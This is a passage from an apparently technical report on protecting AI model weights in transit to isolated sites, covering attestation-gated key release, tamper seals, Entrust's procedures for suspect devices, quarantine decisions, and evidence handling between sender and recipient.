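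1. **Conditions.** The sender signs off the conditions that the receiving hardware and software must meet. The weights stay encrypted until then.
2. **Challenge.** The program that will run the model asks the key broker for a challenge that works only once.
3. **Evidence.** The processor and, if the conditions require it, the accelerator produce attestation reports. These tie together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a transport key for this particular start-up.
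4. **Key release.** The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the weights' key for that program alone. If anything fails to match, it releases nothing.
5. **Revocation.** If the conditions change later, the sender can withdraw access.

The sender should choose the conditions for releasing the key carefully. Cohere, an AI developer that offers encrypted hosting for its models, checks that the hardware is genuine, that its settings are secure and that it is running the expected code. The settings are easy to forget, but a genuine chip running the expected code may still have debugging switched on. The sender should also require evidence from both the GPU and the main processor because, as Intel explains, a GPU's protection depends on a protected environment in the main processor.

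Revocation is the weakest step at an isolated site. The broker can refuse the next request, but a module that is already running has the key in its memory. The sender could grant access for 30 days at a time, and the module would stop unless a courier brought a renewal. That would limit how long a compromised module keeps working, but an uncompromised module would also stop if the courier were late.

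The 91 tests are split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They check the logic of the reference software using made-up certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The public demonstration is also limited, because the broker and the protected program run in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. A developer whose code passes all 91 tests therefore knows the code works as written, but still has to test the actual machine.

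OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those trials are more relevant, but the results come from the company itself, and the trials took place in cloud data centres, where an intruder has far less opportunity than in a van.

Even if every check passes, a valid signature does not prove that the report came from the authorised chip, as OPAQUE acknowledges. An attacker who had extracted the chip's signing key, as researchers showed was possible in 2025, could forge a report with a valid signature. The broker would then encrypt the weights' decryption key for the attacker and record a successful release.

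Other sellers are less candid. When Corvex (2026) announced a similar product in March, its co-chief executive Seth Demsey said, "Protection is no longer a policy choice; it's a certainty." But the product relies on Nvidia and Intel features, and both companies exclude physical attacks from the threats those features are meant to stop.

### Does a late key make seals unnecessary?

There is a strong argument that seals are unnecessary if the sender encrypts and signs the weights and withholds the key until the end. A thief would get 10¹² bytes of unreadable data, altered files would fail the hash check, and a stolen box would cost only the price of the hardware.

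For a passive drive, this largely holds. The drive never receives the key, because the recipient's servers read the encrypted files and decrypt them in their own memory. Someone who opened the drive on the way has at most a copy of the encrypted files and would still need the key to leak from somewhere else. The main exception is that someone could alter the drive's electronics so that it attacks the computer it is plugged into. The site can reduce that risk by reading the drive on a separate computer that passes on only files with the right hashes. A seal is still worth a few dollars as a warning of tampering, but the secrecy of the weights hardly depends on it.

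A sealed computer will later hold the decryption key. An intruder can add a small recording device on Wednesday and leave it idle until the recipient has finished the checks, the broker has released the key and the processors have loaded it. Attestation does not detect an added device that only records signals.

The device also needs to send out very little. If the intruder copied the encrypted drives during the trip, they need only the 256-bit key, which the device could send in 4 minutes and 16 seconds at one bit per second. The 1 kbit/s outgoing link would take centuries to leak the terabyte, but it could leak the key in about a quarter of a second. A slow link therefore protects the weights only if nobody has already copied them in encrypted form.

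Memory encryption makes recording harder, but the attacks of 2025 bypassed it. The seals and mesh are therefore the main evidence that a sealed computer contains no recorder when the key is released, and delaying the release makes them more important.

### How Entrust handles a suspect device

Entrust's customers face much the same problem. The company makes nShield hardware security modules, which it ships to customers who will later put valuable keys in them. Entrust's *Supply and Transportation* and its companion pages give instructions that amount to a working procedure:

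1. Use a courier that reports the delivery's progress and requires a signature. Do the same whenever the device moves again.
2. Inspect the packaging, for example for tape that somebody has cut and resealed.
3. Inspect the device. On the nShield Connect, a unit with its own case, this means looking at the holographic seal, the fit of the lid, every surface and the vents, then reading the tamper log.
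4. Check the signatures on the software before installing it. Compare Entrust's signing key with the fingerprint in the published guide, not with the copy of the key on the disc.
5. If anything fails, quarantine the item and notify the security officer. Keep a suspect device off the live system until someone has verified its integrity.

The Connect comes with a checklist that shows what an intact seal looks like, with one copy in the box and another on the installation disc. An intruder who replaced the seal could also replace the copy in the box. The copy on the disc is safer because Entrust signs the files there. The customer should check those signatures first, then use that copy to inspect the seal.

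Entrust's *Physical Security* explains what to do after a tamper alarm on the nShield Solo XC, a plug-in card. The card erases its unprotected secrets if it detects an abnormal temperature or voltage, a low battery or a failed sensor, and then flashes a code for the cause. The customer can put the card back into service if they find the cause, consider it harmless and have a security policy that allows it. If nobody can find the cause, the customer must treat the card as compromised and either destroy it or return it to Entrust for destruction. This strict rule prevents staff from dismissing an alarm just because they can't see any damage.

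After a tamper event, Entrust's Connect resets itself to its factory state once the lid is closed and the power is on. A minimum number of administrators must then present their smart cards to restore the keys. Under an earlier Entrust manual, the operator could either reset the unit or disable tamper detection first, though Entrust warned against disabling it unless its support staff asked. Entrust was sensible to remove that choice, since an operator under pressure to restart a system might pick the wrong option.

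An alarm also doesn't prove that the erasure worked. If somebody removes the Solo XC's battery, the card can't respond until it next gets mains power. If the card is too badly damaged to start, it never erases its secrets. Entrust therefore tells customers to look for the right flashing code and to physically destroy the card if the code doesn't appear.

### Accept, quarantine, return or destroy?

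Two people should have to agree before a model module goes into service. The recipient's security officer decides whether it is safe to connect to the site's network, and the sender decides whether to release the key. Neither of them should be the manager who has been waiting for the model.

Nobody appears to have published rules for AI modules, so this table adapts Entrust's to the invented shipment.

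| Finding | What to do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Seal damaged, attestation good | Quarantine. Accept if an inspection finds a harmless cause and no added part, otherwise return | Security officer, then sender |
| Heartbeats missing, log complete | Accept if the log shows nothing unusual during the gap, otherwise quarantine | Sender |
| Hash mismatch in the weights | Quarantine and do not load. Replace the files if the cause is a known error, otherwise return | Security officer, then sender |
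| Keys erased | Quarantine. Install new keys if the cause is known and harmless, otherwise return or destroy | Both together |
| Power and a cable connected at the depot, no enclosure alarm | Quarantine until somebody explains it | Both together |

A damaged seal calls for an inspection even if the attestation report is good, because an added listening device would not change the report. The inspection should start with the sender's photographs and the enclosure's log. If these don't settle the matter, the recipient can weigh the module or, if its sensors allow, X-ray it.

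Missing heartbeats are the least serious of these findings. The sender has the log hashes from the messages before and after the gap, and can check that the log on arrival matches both. If it does, and the sensors recorded nothing odd, the van was probably out of range.

If a hash doesn't match, the recipient can find out which of the 250,000 pieces are wrong. If all of them are, the sender may have loaded the wrong version. If only one is wrong, the cause could be a failing drive or a small deliberate change. Either way, the sender can restore the model by supplying a fresh copy of that 4 MB piece. But a drive that altered one piece may alter another, so the sender should also replace the drive. If the mismatch is in the start-up software, the broker should refuse to release the key and the module should go back to the sender.

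Erasing the keys protects the weights, but the sender can no longer use them to verify that the module is the one it packed. A thief could deliver a look-alike whose keys appear to have been erased and wait for the recipient to ask for new ones. The sender should therefore have someone identify the module in person before installing new keys.

If the sender never released the key, destroying the module is seldom necessary to protect the weights. Destruction makes sense if the module may contain a transmitter and nobody can move it safely. It also eliminates evidence, so both sides should examine the module first.

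Some failures are not evidence of tampering. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists expired certificates and broker outages alongside mismatched measurements. The broker's administrator can fix an expired certificate while the module stays locked up.

That leaves the 15 minutes at the depot. If a clerk admits to plugging the module in and the depot's camera footage confirms it, both sides could reasonably accept that explanation. If nobody can explain what happened, the two sides should probably follow Entrust's rule for unexplained alarms and send the module back, even though no tamper sensor went off. A developer would lose far more from a stolen frontier model than from a second shipment.

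### An attacker who only scratches the seal

An attacker who cannot read the weights may settle for delaying their delivery. Scratching a seal takes a second. If the site returned every module with a damaged seal, and a replacement needed a day of packing and 72 hours on the road, each scratch would delay the site by four days. The attacker could then scratch the replacement's seal too. Chilling a module until it erases its keys would have a similar effect. Cryptography does little to prevent such delays, and NVIDIA says that confidential computing does not defend against denial of service.

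Ignoring scratches would be worse. After five harmless ones, the staff would stop looking, and the sixth could hide a real intrusion. It is better to make false alarms quick to resolve. If a trained inspector with good photographs can clear a scratched module in four hours, an attacker who scratches it causes a four-hour delay instead of a 96-hour one. The sender can also put the module in a locked outer crate, which would take the ordinary knocks and keep an attacker from reaching the seals in a second.

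Both sides should count alarms by carrier and depot. If accidents damage 2% of seals, three damaged seals in a row would happen by chance only once in 125,000 sets of three deliveries. After three in a row, the two sides should change the route and look for someone who may be damaging the seals deliberately. The site should keep its old module running until the new one has passed every check, so that an alarm delays the upgrade but doesn't stop the work.

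### Spare modules and new keys

A spare at the site can cut a four-day delay to an hour or two. If each of two modules has an independent 10% chance of being quarantined, both will be quarantined only 1% of the time. But an attacker who knows both routes can scratch both modules, so a spare that arrived months earlier is safer than one that travels the same week. The spare needs mains power or fresh batteries in storage, or its monitoring circuit will lose power and erase its keys.

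Each spare also gives thieves another module to steal. The sender should encrypt the weights in each module with a different key, so that a key stolen from one cannot decrypt another. It should also withhold a spare's key until somebody needs that spare.

When a harmless alarm has erased a module's keys, the sender can usually restore it without shipping another terabyte:

1. The sender's representative inspects the module and compares it with the photographs and parts list from dispatch.
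2. The module creates a new identity key pair inside its tamper-responsive memory.
3. The representative signs a certificate for the new public key.
4. The sender encrypts the weights' key with the new public key and sends it to the module.

The encrypted weights stay as they are, since only the protection around their 32-byte key has changed. Changing that protection is not enough if the key itself may have leaked. The sender can re-encrypt the weights in the module under a different key, but the old key will still decrypt a thief's copy.

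### Evidence that both sides will accept

A returned module can easily lead to an argument about who damaged it and who pays. NVIDIA recommends that the parties to a confidential deployment agree beforehand on the signed software, the expected measurements, the logging rules, the attestation evidence and the conditions for releasing the key. They can usually do this without inspecting each other's source code. For a shipment, the contract should also specify how much damage to a seal counts as a failed check, who may inspect it and how quickly, and who pays for a false alarm.

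Records that one side could have made alone, such as the heartbeats, are weak evidence. A report that the module signed with its private key is better evidence, and so is a handover form that both people signed, with the latest log hash written on it.

How staff handle the module in quarantine also affects the evidence. Two people, one acting for each side, should photograph the module before anyone touches the seals. They should then copy the log while the monitoring circuit still has power, and lock the module away under a seal from each side.

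If they call in an outside expert, the expert doesn't need access to the model. Similarly, NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says the staff who run a protected server need signals about its health, failures and attestation, but not weights, keys or users' questions.

An expert could work faster if every manufacturer's evidence had the same format. OPAQUE developed such a format, TRACE, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and in August 2026 contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026). TRACE is for programs that are already running, so the two sides would still need their own records of the seals, the depot and the handovers.
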